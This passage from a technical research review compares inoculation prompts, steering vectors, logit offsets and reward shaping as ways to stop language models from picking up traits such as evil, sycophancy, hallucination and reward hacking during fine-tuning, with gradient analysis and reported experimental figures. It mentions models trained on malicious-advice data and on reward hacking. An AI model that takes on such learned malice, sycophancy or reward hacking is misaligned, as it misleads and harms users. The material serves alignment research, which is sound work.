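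The match also changes with depth. When Heyman and Vandeputte added a constant vector at one layer, the activations at that layer were further from the prompted ones than if they had added nothing. In later layers the activations were closer, so the network partly turned the constant addition into something more like a prompt's effect. Constant vectors added at every layer and trained to imitate the prompt came much closer to that effect.

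These measurements come from models with fixed weights, but they matter for training because a weight's gradient is the sum of error times activity over all tokens. An added Δ_t contributes the extra term

Σ_t δ_t Δ_tᵀ

Suppose two tokens have errors of −0.5 and +0.5. A vector that adds 1 at both tokens contributes −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. A prompt that adds 2 at the first token and nothing at the second has the same average strength, but contributes −1. The vector and the prompt can therefore update a weight differently even when the errors are the same. A prompt may also fit the training answers better because it can add malice only where it is needed, which would help explain why prompts lower the training loss.

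A prompt's effect also depends on the weights that training is changing. In preliminary runs on reward hacking and Reddit replies, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation sometimes became less effective with more training steps. They suspect that fine-tuning gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction, and suggest mixing in ordinary instruction-following data to preserve it.

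## Adding an offset to the logits or the loss

An offset to the logits can be fixed, like a steering vector, or vary from token to token, like a prompt's effect. A trainer can add the same list of numbers at every position, or run a second model that computes a new list for each context. The fixed list is simpler, but it can't reproduce the effect of a trait such as malice.

### Constant offsets

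A constant offset b has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, and it changes the probabilities to

p′(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(b_y)

A logit offset of 2 multiplies a token's probability relative to tokens with no offset by about 7.4, whatever text came before it. Adding a vector v after the last layer has nearly the same effect because, apart from normalisation, it adds W_U v to the logits at every position.

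Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, worked out when a constant offset is enough. They start from the exponential tilt, which applies to whole answers, and derive what it requires at each token. Let Z(x, y_<t, y) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the starting model might finish the answer if y comes next. The best policy is then

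softmax(z + log Z(x, y_<t, ·))

A reward for whole answers therefore becomes a per-token offset that depends on everything written so far. A constant offset can replace it only if log Z is the sum of δ(y), which is the same in every context, and a term that is the same for every token at a given position. The softmax ignores the second term.

Malice doesn't split in this way. The word "ignore" is malicious in "Ignore her objections" but kind in "Ignore people who tell you to cut her off". If the ideal offset for the word is +2 in the first context and −2 in the second, and the two contexts are equally common, the best constant offset is zero. Much malicious advice, such as a suggestion to tell someone that her friends don't really understand her, also contains no suspicious words.

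Training with a constant offset would also skew the model's predictions once the offset is removed. If training fits the data distribution q exactly with an offset b_y added to the logit of each token y, removing the offset leaves p(y) ∝ q(y) · exp(−b_y). A model trained with an offset of +2 on "ignore" would then avoid the word in both malicious and kind sentences.

Constant offsets work for traits that depend on particular tokens. Cohen and colleagues trained one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without changing the model's weights, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. Another offset, meant to shorten answers, cut their average length from 941 to 864 tokens, whereas reinforcement learning with a LoRA adapter cut it to 466. The offsets mostly made layout tokens, digits and cues for ending the answer more likely.

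In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method on style. They scored how typical each token is of a class of text, then added 1.5 to the logits of the more typical half of the model's 100 most likely next tokens. A judge recognised the intended reading level in 84.5% of the texts, but recognised only 38.5% of the texts meant to be toxic. DExperts, which uses two auxiliary models to compute its offset in each context, has a reported recall of 58.3% on the same toxicity test. The 58.3% seems to be an average over toxic and non-toxic texts, because it doesn't otherwise fit the reported F1 score, so it isn't directly comparable with the 38.5%.

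### Product of experts

Research on language understanding has mostly used offsets from a second model. In a typical task, a model must decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Many datasets contain shortcuts. In one of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' examples, the first sentence is "Kids work at computers with a teacher's help" and the second is "There is no teacher in the room". A model can often guess the right label, contradiction, from the word "no" without using the first sentence.

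To discourage such guessing, the trainer adds the log-probabilities of a frozen biased model, log p_B, to the main model's logits, as in the methods mentioned earlier. Here the biased model sees only the second sentence. Adding log-probabilities multiplies probabilities, hence the name "product of experts". The combined prediction and the loss for the correct label y are

c = softmax(z + log p_B)

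L = −log c_y = −z_y − log p_B(y) + log Σ_k exp(z_k + log p_B(k))

Since p_B is frozen, the derivative with respect to the main model's logit for label k is

∂L/∂z_k = c_k − 1[k = y]

where the last term is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. This is the usual error at the logits, with c in place of the main model's own probabilities. As p_B(y) approaches 1, so does c_y, and the error vanishes for every label.

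For example, suppose the main model gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50.

| Biased model's probabilities | Correct label | Combined probability of correct label | Error on correct label | Error in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Contradiction | 0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | Contradiction | 0.571 | −0.429 | −0.500 |
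| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | Contradiction | 0.947 | −0.053 | −0.500 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | Entailment | 0.026 | −0.974 | −0.750 |

In the third row, the products are 0.0125, 0.0125 and 0.45, and dividing the last by their sum gives 0.947. The biased model has to be both confident and right to reduce the main model's error by much. In the second row it favours the correct label, but the main model still gets 86% of the usual error. In the fourth row the shortcut is misleading, so the main model gets a larger error than usual.

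Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also proposed debiased focal loss, which leaves the logits unchanged and multiplies the main model's ordinary loss by (1 − p_B(y))^γ, usually with γ = 2. In the third row the weight is 0.01, so the error shrinks to −0.005. A weight scales the errors on all three labels by the same factor, whereas an offset also changes their proportions. In the fourth row, ordinary training gives errors of −0.750, 0.250 and 0.500, and the product gives −0.974, 0.026 and 0.947. With the product, most of the correction goes into lowering contradiction, the label the shortcut suggests.

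### Using a malicious model as the expert

A trainer could use a malicious language model as the biased expert, but adding its full log-probabilities would go wrong. If the combined prediction fits the data, softmax(z + log p_B) = q, and the main model alone ends at

p(y) ∝ q(y) / p_B(y)

If the malicious model matches the data exactly, this ratio is the same for every token. The ideal main model would then sample its next token uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary.

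The problem appears even with two possible words. Suppose the starting model p₀ chooses "gaslight" 10% of the time and "listen" 90%. In both the training data and the malicious model p_B's outputs, "gaslight" appears 90% of the time. With log p_B added, the combined model starts at 50% "gaslight", and training pushes it up to 90%. After the trainer removes the offset, the main model still chooses "gaslight" half the time.

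The offset should instead be the difference between the malicious model and the starting model:

b = log p_malicious − log p₀

The combined model then starts at 90%, which already fits the data, so the average gradient at the logits is zero and the main model stays at 10%. This is a version of the score A_u for each token. The trait model also needs its own training data, because a model trained on useful but malicious answers would also make the combined model useful, leaving nothing for the main model to learn.

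### Early results and later reruns

Early results were encouraging. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to check claims against evidence, using a biased model that saw only the claims. The test set paired each claim with evidence for and against it, so the claim alone did not reveal the answer. Accuracy on this set rose from 56.5% to 66.3% with product of experts and to 64.0% with debiased focal loss. Accuracy on ordinary examples barely changed with product of experts (86.0% to 86.5%) but fell to 83.1% with debiased focal loss.

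*Guide the Learner* (Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar, 2023) reran several of these methods with six random seeds and found large discrepancies from the published numbers. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts still raised accuracy on claim checking, from 56.5% to 64.3%. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts based on shared words, the same method raised accuracy only from 62.9% to 63.6%, well within the variation between seeds. The version with a small frozen biased model, from *Learning from others' mistakes*, reached 68.0% on HANS, but its accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 84.7% to 81.1%.

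Modarressi and colleagues attribute part of the drop in accuracy on ordinary examples to underused training data. When a biased model labels an example correctly for a bad reason, product of experts reduces what the main model learns from it, even if the main model would have used a good reason. They used the ordinary loss instead whenever the two models seemed to rely on different words. This reached 68.1% on HANS, with a smaller drop on ordinary examples, where accuracy was 82.8%.

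In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) applied a related idea to the 14-million-parameter model ELECTRA-small. Accuracy stayed almost the same (89.3% and 89.1%), while agreement with a model that saw only the second sentence fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. Mathew weights each example by about 1/confidence^1.5, where confidence is the biased model's highest probability for any label, rather than adding log-probabilities as the title suggests. With three labels, confidence is at least one third, so the largest weight is only about five times the smallest and no example drops out. The weight also doesn't depend on whether the biased model is right, so examples where it is confidently wrong, which product of experts emphasises, get less weight here.

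How much bias this removed is unclear. A perfect classifier would agree with the biased model as often as the biased model is right, and Mathew gives that accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%. The 45.0% agreement is about what a perfect classifier would show if the lower figure is correct, but if the higher one is, both models agreed with the biased model less often than a perfect classifier would. The result is therefore weak support for product of experts as usually defined.

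### Better behaviour, more readable bias

These tests all measure the models' answers, but Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, looked at what the models represent internally. They trained BERT normally and with several debiasing methods, using five random seeds for each. They then removed the final classifier and recorded the vector it would have received for each sentence pair.

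A linear probe predicted from this vector alone whether the pair contained a shortcut. One probe tested for negative words such as "no" and "never", another for pairs in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, and a third for pairs in which the second sentence is a subsequence of the first. For instance, "The actor danced" is a subsequence of "The doctor near the actor danced", but the first sentence doesn't entail it. Half of the pairs in each probing set contained the shortcut, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

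Accuracy is a crude measure of how readable a feature is, because a probe may reach a high score only after a lot of training. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore measured how quickly the probe learns. They trained it on the first 2% of the examples, recorded how well it predicted the next batch, added that batch to its training data and repeated the process. The total prediction loss is the number of bits needed to send the answers to someone who has only the vectors. Compression is the number of bits needed when guessing divided by this total. Guessing takes one bit per example, so a compression of 3.2 means about 0.31 bits per example. Higher compression means that the shortcut is easier to read.

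The table gives results for MultiNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, with a very small version of BERT as the biased model. The accuracy columns cover only HANS examples where the shortcut wrongly suggests entailment.

| Training | Compression, shared words | Accuracy, shared words | Compression, subsequence | Accuracy, subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, frozen biased model | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
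| Product of experts, trained together | 4.2 | 73.1% | 4.3 | 27.2% |
| Focal loss, frozen biased model | 4.8 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |
| Focal loss, trained together | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

Compression was 1.9 before fine-tuning and 1.4 with random weights. Ordinary fine-tuning made the shortcuts easier to read, and every debiasing method made them even easier to read, although the models relied on them less. Raising γ in the focal loss from 1 to 4 also increased compression. Probes for nine other properties, such as verb tense and sentence length, mostly found only small differences between debiased and ordinary models, so the debiased models had not simply become more informative in general.

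The pattern had exceptions. In SNLI, another set of sentence pairs, two methods left the word-overlap shortcuts less readable than ordinary training did but still improved accuracy on HANS. Mendelson and Belinkov also measured the correlation between compression and robustness for seven combinations of shortcut and dataset. It was positive in six, from 0.29 to 0.76, and −0.26 for negative words in MultiNLI. Each correlation comes from only six to eight models, so the individual values are rough.

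The focal loss's weights may explain the increase. Suppose a shortcut points to the right label 90% of the time, and the biased model gives that label a probability of 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. With γ = 2, examples that follow the shortcut have a total weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those that break it have 0.1 × 0.95² ≈ 0.090. In the weighted data, the shortcut's usual label is therefore right only 9% of the time. The shortcut is useful again because its usual label is now probably wrong, so representing it clearly can help the model lower its loss. With γ = 1 the two totals are nearly equal, which fits the rise in compression as γ increases.

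A model that had reversed the shortcut would also do well on the accuracy columns above, because they include only examples where the shortcut is wrong. On the balanced claim-checking test, where a reversal wouldn't help, compression rose only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31. Mendelson and Belinkov didn't test this explanation, and it applies less well to product of experts. If the biased model estimates the shortcut's strength correctly, the offset in product of experts cancels the shortcut without reversing it.

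Either way, improved answers are poor evidence that training has removed a feature from the network, because the final classifier can ignore a feature that the layers below represent clearly. A readable feature isn't necessarily harmful, since negation is relevant to contradiction and a chat model has to recognise malice to refuse it. A model trained with a malicious offset at the logits might likewise give harmless answers while its activations still separate malicious from harmless text. All the debiasing methods in this experiment changed the outputs or the loss, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding a prompt or vector would have made the shortcuts less readable.

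### Reward shaping

In preference training, the counterpart of a logit offset is the reward correction r′ = r − λs, where s is a trait score. Bhalla and colleagues call this reward shaping. For traits such as formality and overconfidence, they computed s using a vector from the middle of the network, similar to a persona vector. They measured how far each token's activation pointed along the vector and took the highest value as the answer's score. The correction is therefore applied at the loss, although the score is computed from hidden activations.

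With direct preference optimization, the corrected loss is a product of experts with two classes. The model in effect predicts which of two answers people preferred, and the probability it gives to the preferred one is

σ(β·Δ_θ + λ·Δs)

where Δ_θ is the model's shift towards the preferred answer, as before, and Δs is that answer's trait score minus the rejected answer's. The term λ·Δs is the log-odds from a frozen expert that judges answers only by the trait. If that expert favours the rejected answer by 9 to 1, the initial error rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

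The logit being corrected here belongs to the choice between two answers, however, and not to the next token. The gradient for a pair is

−β · σ(−β·Δ_θ − λ·Δs) · ∇[log π(preferred) − log π(rejected)]

so at any given weights, the trait score changes only the size of the pair's gradient. The useful and malicious words in an answer are scaled alike, and the model can separate them only by comparing many pairs. An offset to the next-token logits changes the error at each token individually.

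The two corrections can still have the same ideal result. According to Cohen and colleagues' derivation, any reward for whole answers corresponds to a context-dependent offset at each token. Suppose a malicious answer has a score of 1, a harmless one has a score of 0, and λ/β is 4.39. If the starting model's answers are malicious half the time after one word and a tenth of the time after another, the correction lowers the first word's logit by about 0.58 relative to the second's. The correction depends only on the answers each word tends to lead to, so neither word has to be malicious itself.

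The match is more direct when s is the answer's log-probability under a malicious model minus its log-probability under the starting model, because this score is a sum over tokens. Subtracting the score from the reward still differs slightly from adding its per-token terms to the logits during training, because subtracting from the reward rescales the probabilities once for the whole answer, while adding to the logits rescales them at every token. If the data come from the malicious model and λ = β, this difference disappears, and both methods ideally return the starting model.

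### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published an experiment that fine-tunes a language model on trait data with a trait model's logits added and then removes them, let alone one that compares this with steering a hidden layer and with prompting on the same data. Bhalla and colleagues ran the nearest comparison, testing reward shaping alongside steering and prompts, but they read the trait scores from activations. Riché and colleagues' inoculation adapter also uses a frozen model of the trait, but applies it throughout the hidden layers. The evidence for logit offsets therefore comes mainly from small classifiers with three labels and shortcuts that a second model can learn easily. A language model, by contrast, chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and an error in one token affects the rest of the answer.

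## How steering vectors and prompts change the training signal

Vectors and prompts have been compared directly with each other, but not with logit offsets. Grant and colleagues measured the direction in which malicious training answers push a model's activations, and how a vector or a prompt changes that push. In the first version of their paper, from April 2026, they concluded that the two methods work through "distinct mechanisms". They later reran the experiments with different settings. In the revised paper, they are more cautious, treating the change along the trait direction as one effect of steering and leaving open how prompts work.

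### The gradient along the trait direction

At each token t, the gradient cosine measures how closely −∂L/∂h_t, the direction that would lower the loss fastest, matches the persona vector v:

C_t = cos(−∂L/∂h_t, v)

Grant and colleagues average it over all tokens. A positive average is an amplifying signal, meaning that the model would fit the data better if its activations moved further towards the trait. A negative average is an attenuating signal, which favours moving back. (The April version uses the opposite signs.)

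The main measurements were taken at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, on 200 sequences of the heavy evil data. The cosine was 0.0122 with nothing added, −0.0214 with the evil vector at strength 2, and 0.0023 with the evil prompts. The vector reversed the signal, while the prompts removed about four fifths of it.

These cosines are small. Two random directions in the stream's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in magnitude. Unlike random cosines, though, these do not average out to zero over many tokens.

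A random vector of the same length also creates an attenuating signal along its own direction, because any large addition disturbs the model's predictions and moving the stream back would lower the loss. But the data had no amplifying signal along the random direction, and the random vector left the amplifying signal along the evil direction in place. In Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, too, only the evil vector reversed the amplifying signal.

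Grant and colleagues repeated the measurement for six other traits, each with its own data, vector and prompts. The vector's strength was 9 for hallucination and 2 for the rest.

| Trait | Nothing added | Trait vector | Trait prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0023 |
| Sycophancy | −0.0013 | −0.0233 | −0.0070 |
| Hallucination | 0.0090 | −0.0436 | 0.0057 |
| Pirate speech | 0.0233 | −0.0517 | −0.0148 |
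| Spanish | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | −0.0018 |
| Capital letters | 0.0055 | −0.0238 | −0.0061 |
| Optimism | 0.0062 | −0.0331 | −0.0053 |

Prompts also reversed the training signal for pirate speech, Spanish, capital letters and optimism, so the contrast seen with evil is not general. Even an evil prompt reversed the signal in Llama-3.1-8B (from 0.0034 to −0.0063). In most cases the vector had a larger effect than the prompt, but this is a difference of degree that depends on the chosen strength.

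The signal also changes during training. In an unprotected run on the evil data, it fell from 0.0122 to −0.0041 as the model learned the trait. With the vector present, it rose from −0.0226 to −0.0040 as the weights adapted to the vector. With the vector switched off, those same adapted weights gave a signal of 0.0308, compared with 0.0122 before training. Without the vector, the steered model was further from fitting malicious data than the original model, as it would be if its lower layers had learned to cancel the vector.

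### From the gradient to the activations

Training moves activations only indirectly, by changing weights, so the cosine could be misleading. For each of 100 sequences, Grant and colleagues took one plain gradient step on all the weights, with or without a steering vector or prompt. They then removed any such addition and measured how the activations had moved. Compared with a step that used neither, steering turned the movement away from the evil vector in every sequence at layers 20 and 24, and in 88% at layer 16. Prompts did so in 93% of sequences at layers 20 and 24, and in 67% at layer 16. Both methods therefore change the real update in the direction the cosine suggests.

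The difference was clearer after full training. Unprotected training raised the model's average projection on the evil direction by 5.7 from its original value. Training with prompts raised it by 2.2, so the model still moved towards the trait, but less than half as far. Training with the vector lowered it by 7.0.

However, the evil direction is only a small part of what changes in the gradient. For each sequence, Grant and colleagues subtracted the unprotected gradient from the protected one, then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which they differed. A single direction accounted for 65.2% of the differences' total squared length with steering and 38.9% with prompts. But this main direction had a cosine of only 0.254 with the evil vector for steering and 0.154 for prompts. Squaring 0.254 gives 6.5%, and even if the second direction made up as much of the remainder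 as it could, at most about 7.8% of steering's total change would lie along the evil vector.

The April version described the change as lying mainly along the vector, but the revision drops this claim. The difference in alignment also disappears with stronger protection. At a steering strength of 9, the main direction had a cosine of 0.154 with the evil vector, almost the same as the 0.152 for a single strong prompt. The change was still more concentrated for steering (75.8% against 42.3%).

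### Imitating a prompt with vectors

If a prompt works by shifting activations, adding the same shift as a vector might have the same effect on training. Grant and colleagues ran 2,340 evil sequences through the model with and without the evil prompts and averaged the difference in activations at each layer, using only the tokens after the prompt. At layer 20, the averaged difference had a cosine similarity of 0.61 with the evil vector. They then added each layer's averaged difference at all 28 layers, at a strength of 1, and compared the gradients on other sequences.

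The steering vectors that imitated the prompts protected the model, but they moved the gradient away from the prompts' gradient instead of reproducing it. Averaged over layers, the cosine similarity to the prompts' gradient was 0.428 with the vectors and 0.665 without protection. The unprotected gradient was closer at every layer.

There are two likely reasons. The averaged vectors are the same at every token, whereas Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt's effect varies a lot from token to token. Adding a vector at every layer also counts the shift more than once, because the additions accumulate in the residual stream. The researchers tried strengths down to 0.25 and found the best match at zero, but over 28 layers even a quarter of each vector could add up to more than the prompt's shift. A fairer test would add at each layer only the increase in the shift since the previous layer.

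The experiment therefore rules out one way of turning a prompt into vectors, but prompts may still work through activations, as *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* suggests.

### Changing the gradient directly

Measurements like these cannot show whether the signal along the trait direction affects what the model learns. Grant and colleagues tested this by editing the gradient during training. Let g be −∂L/∂h at one token, v the evil vector scaled to length 1, and s = g·v the component of g along it. The edit replaces s and leaves the rest of g alone:

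- Attenuate: s becomes −|s|.
- Amplify: s becomes +|s|.
- Neutralize: s becomes 0.

Training made one pass through the heavy evil data, with the edit applied to every token at the output of every layer. The table gives the models' evil scores after training.

| Protection | No edit | Attenuate | Amplify | Neutralize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Evil vector | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
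| Evil prompts | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

Forcing the component to attenuate kept the trait out almost completely, and the model still wrote coherent text (81.8, compared with 89.4 without the edit). The same edits along a random direction left the unprotected model's evil score between 90.2 and 91.8. Forcing the component to amplify could even create the trait from harmless data, raising the evil score to 97.7, although coherence fell to 47.5. Forcing the signal along the evil direction can therefore clearly cause or prevent the trait.

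However, neutralizing the component left the unprotected model at 89.6, so ordinary training can still teach malice through other directions. The edit also doesn't keep the activations fixed, because the attention part of each layer receives some of its gradient through the feed-forward part, and that share can still point along v.

Steering relies partly on the component. Without it, the evil vector lowered the score by 46 points, from 89.6 to 43.2, instead of the usual 66. About 70% of the protection must therefore have come from something else, perhaps the other directions in which the vector changes the gradient, or its effect on the activity that reaches the upper layers. The prompts' protection did not depend on the component at all. Prompts remove most of the signal along the evil direction, but removing that signal by hand does not protect the model, so prompts must work in some other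 way.

The rise of almost 20 points, to 43.2, may depend on the settings. In the April version, which used a weaker vector and a different learning-rate schedule, neutralizing barely affected steering (7.8 to 9.9). The rise is well outside the range of noise suggested by the revised runs, where edits along a random direction moved the steered score to between 20.8 and 31.0.

Forced attenuation also imitates steering poorly over longer runs. The signal from a steering vector fades as the weights adapt, while the edit imposes the same sign at every token and every step. When the researchers applied the edit for three passes through the data, the projection on the evil vector ran from −22.8 to −859.8 and the model produced only incoherent text. The edits show the direction in which the signal acts, but they don't measure how much of steering's protection comes from it.

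### Why the loss can rise

Grant and colleagues also measured the loss on the heavy evil data before training. It was 3.70 per token with nothing added, 3.36 with the evil prompts, and 3.97 with the evil vector at a strength of 2. The geometric mean probability per token was therefore about 40% higher with the prompts and about 24% lower with the vector than with nothing added.

The rise with the vector follows from the same gradients as the attenuating signal. Because steering adds εv at every position without affecting the layers below, each steered activation changes by exactly v for each unit of ε. The chain rule then gives

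dL/dε = Σ_t ⟨∇_{h_t} L, v⟩

The left side is the rate at which the loss rises as the trainer strengthens the vector. The right side is the total gradient along v, which is the signal with its sign reversed. A slightly stronger vector therefore lowers the loss if the total signal is amplifying and raises it if the signal is attenuating. The signal changes from amplifying to attenuating where the loss reaches its minimum. Since a rising loss and an attenuating signal describe the same slope, they are not independent pieces of evidence.

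The identity concerns the slope of the loss, not its level. In Qwen3-4B, the evil vector at a strength of 2 made the signal attenuating (−0.0233). The loss had passed its minimum and was rising, but it was still 0.112 below its unprotected value.

The identity also applies to the sum of the projections, whereas the gradient cosine weights every token equally. Suppose one token has a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of −0.05, and another has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.10. The average cosine is 0.025, which looks amplifying, but the projections add up to −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4, so the total signal is attenuating. In practice, the two measures mostly agree. Grant and colleagues traced 44 curves of loss against strength, using two vectors, two datasets and eleven prompt conditions. The cosine always changed sign within 0.41 of the strength that gave the lowest loss, and the median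 gap was 0.18.

With the evil prompts, the loss in these curves was lowest when the evil vector's strength was closer to zero, because the prompts had already supplied part of what the vector would have added.

### How well explaining away fits

The loss provides a direct test of the explaining-away account. A_u, the score used by Bhalla and colleagues, is the drop in an answer's total loss when the prompt or vector is present. For a typical 200-token answer, the figures above give a score of about +68 for the prompts and −54 for the vector. The prompts made the malicious answers easier to predict, as the account requires. At this strength, the vector made them harder to predict but still protected the model.

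Supporters of the account can reasonably reply that the tilt formula depends on how an answer's score compares with those of other answers to the same question. If the vector lowers the probability of harmless answers even more than that of malicious ones, it can still account for the malice. The loss on malicious data alone can't rule this out. But the vector must then be moving probability to some third kind of text, perhaps incoherent or malicious in a different style, and training has to correct for that too.

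Overshooting on malice alone does not explain a loss above the unprotected level. In the earlier example, where 90% of the training answers are malicious and the starting model is malicious 10% of the time, the loss on the choice between malicious and harmless answers is 2.08. An intervention that raises the model's malice to 90% lowers this loss to 0.33. One that raises malice to 99% is too strong and gives an attenuating signal, but the loss is still only 0.47. The rise to 3.97 suggests that the evil vector also worsens predictions that have little to do with malice, which is plausible because it adds the same amount at every token.

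The account is harder to reconcile with how protection varies with strength. In its simple form, a steering vector or prompt protects fully once it makes the model fit the data, and stronger ones overshoot. The training signal along the evil vector crosses zero at a strength of about 0.56, so the loss is lowest near there. But steering prevented only about 9 points of the trait at a strength of 0.5, and less than a third of it at 1. Most of the protection came at higher strengths, where the loss was rising.

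The gradient edits suggest why. At the loss minimum, the total signal along v is zero, and neutralizing that component by hand gave the unprotected model little protection. A vector has to make the signal attenuating, not just zero, before it can offset the malice that the model learns through other directions. "Compensation" therefore describes the effect of strong vectors better than "explaining away" does.

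Explaining away fits prompts better, because they lower the loss and bring the signal close to zero. It also fits the results in a model that has already learned the trait. Such a model already predicts the malicious data well, and in one case the unprotected signal had gone from 0.0141 to −0.0039. A prompt can then do little to lower the loss further, while a vector still creates its own attenuating signal (−0.0414), which would help explain why vectors remove an existing trait more effectively. But the evidence that prompts work by lowering the loss is only correlational, because no experiment has yet varied how much a prompt lowers the loss while holding everything else about the prompt fixed.

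### Predicting which vectors protect

Computing the gradient cosine takes one forward and backward pass over a few hundred examples, so it could help a trainer choose a vector before a full run. In the April version, Grant and colleagues tested this by using each of two vectors against the other trait. At a strength of 5, the evil vector produced a clear attenuating signal along the evil direction on evil data and along the sycophancy direction on sycophantic data. The sycophancy vector produced one only along the sycophancy direction. The evil vector should therefore protect against sycophancy, but the sycophancy vector should not protect against evil.

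Training confirmed this. On evil data, the unprotected score was 90.8. The evil vector lowered it to 42.6, while the sycophancy vector lowered it only to 81.2, even at high strengths. On sycophantic data, the score was 50.0 with the sycophancy vector and 57.8 with the evil vector at a strength of 5.

The angle between the two vectors can't explain this asymmetry alone, because it is the same both ways. For small ε, adding εu changes the total signal along v by −ε·uᵀHv, where H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activations. H is symmetric, so on the same data, two vectors of equal length would change the signal along each other's directions equally. The asymmetry must come from differences between the two datasets, different vector lengths, or strengths too large for this approximation.

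The evidence from other traits is mixed. In Qwen3-4B, Grant and colleagues averaged the gradient over tokens before taking the cosine, which gives larger values. Along the pirate vector, the signal went from 0.1947 to −0.1406 at a strength of 3, and steering prevented pirate speech. Along the hallucination vector, the signal was already −0.1406 without steering, so there was no amplifying signal to reverse, and steering failed. The signal stayed negative at all five layers they tried and at strengths up to 12, so a poor choice of layer or strength probably doesn't explain the failure. An inoculation prompt still reduced hallucination in this model.

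In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hallucination is an exception to the rule. The signal was amplifying at first and changed sign at a steering strength of about 1.14, but even a strength of 9 barely reduced the trait. Perhaps the model learned to hallucinate mainly through other directions, as the unprotected model learned malice when the researchers neutralized the evil component.

Two other traits in the same model are exceptions of the opposite kind. Steering substantially reduced sycophancy even though the data had no amplifying signal along the sycophancy vector. It also blocked Spanish completely at a strength of 2, where the signal was slightly amplifying (0.0015). The Spanish result seems to be an accident of the chosen strength. The vector had raised the loss by 3.6 at a strength of 1.5, and the loss curve then levelled off briefly around 2, so the chain-rule identity implies a signal near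 zero there. At strengths of 1.5 and 3, the signal was strongly attenuating.

The size of the reversal doesn't reliably predict how well steering protects a model either. For evil, the reversal was larger in Llama-3.1-8B than in Qwen3-4B, but steering protected Llama less. The cosine also doesn't explain the difference between using one prompt and several. Training with a single fixed prompt worked much better against sycophancy than drawing from a set of three to five, although their cosines before training were similar. The researchers suspect that consistency from one step to the next matters, which a measurement at a single step can't detect.

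## What happens when the sites are compared on the same data

When a prompt and a vector are compared by training on the same data, either can look far better than the other, depending on the settings chosen for each. On the heavy evil data, the evil vector's protection ranged from weak to almost complete as its strength increased. Results with prompts varied just as much. Training with a single fixed evil prompt left an evil score of 1.7, while drawing from a set of ten prompts left a score of 75.7.

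### Matching the dose

Grant and colleagues match the two methods by their side effects. They train on the all-capitals copy of the evil data and use the share of capitals in the finished model's answers to measure how much harmless learning each method prevented. A program counts the letters, so this measure doesn't depend on a judge.

The strength ε controls the dose of steering. For prompts, the researchers varied the number of prompts in the bank, because larger banks protect less. They chose the smallest bank that preserved at least half of the capitals an unprotected model learns. That bank had three prompts, with 54.8% capitals, and the closest match among steering strengths was 2, with 50.8%. They set this rule before seeing its outcome and applied it to different questions from those used for the main results.

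The table shows some of the runs on the main questions, arranged so that neighbouring prompt and vector runs have similar shares of capitals.

| Protection during training | Evil score | Capital letters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 10 prompts | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Vector, strength 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 5 prompts | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| Vector, strength 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| 3 prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
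| Vector, strength 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| 2 prompts | 2.1 | 2.4% |
| Vector, strength 6 | 4.3 | 4.1% |

At the chosen doses, the two methods are about equal. At gentler doses, the vector is clearly better, with an evil score 16 to 20 points lower for nearly the same share of capitals. At the strongest doses, both methods block almost everything. A tie at one dose therefore doesn't mean the methods are equivalent.

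The match also depends on how long training lasts. After the first of three passes through the data, the model trained with three prompts had learned only 9% as many capitals as an unprotected model. After the third pass, it had learned 51% as many. Over the same period, its evil score rose from 9% to 35% of the unprotected model's score. Someone who stopped after the first pass would conclude that prompts protect very well but also block harmless learning.

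The result also depends on which tokens count toward the loss. When Grant and colleagues counted only the response tokens, their rule selected the same two doses, but three prompts now let through 75.1% of the capitals. The evil score was 23.9 with prompts and 33.9 with the vector, so prompts did somewhat better.

A different harmless trait could change the ranking again. In one test, the unwanted trait was writing in capitals and the harmless one was answering in Spanish. A capitals vector at strength 1 removed the capitals and left the Spanish almost intact, while prompts about capitals blocked both traits at every bank size.

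### New traits and existing traits

In the main runs, without the added capitals, three prompts protected about as well as the vector. On the heavy data, the prompts lowered the evil score from 91.7 to 31.6, and the vector lowered it to 33.3. On the medium data, the score was 2.0 with the prompts and 1.3 with the vector. The evil score levelled off early in training with the vector but rose gradually with the prompts.

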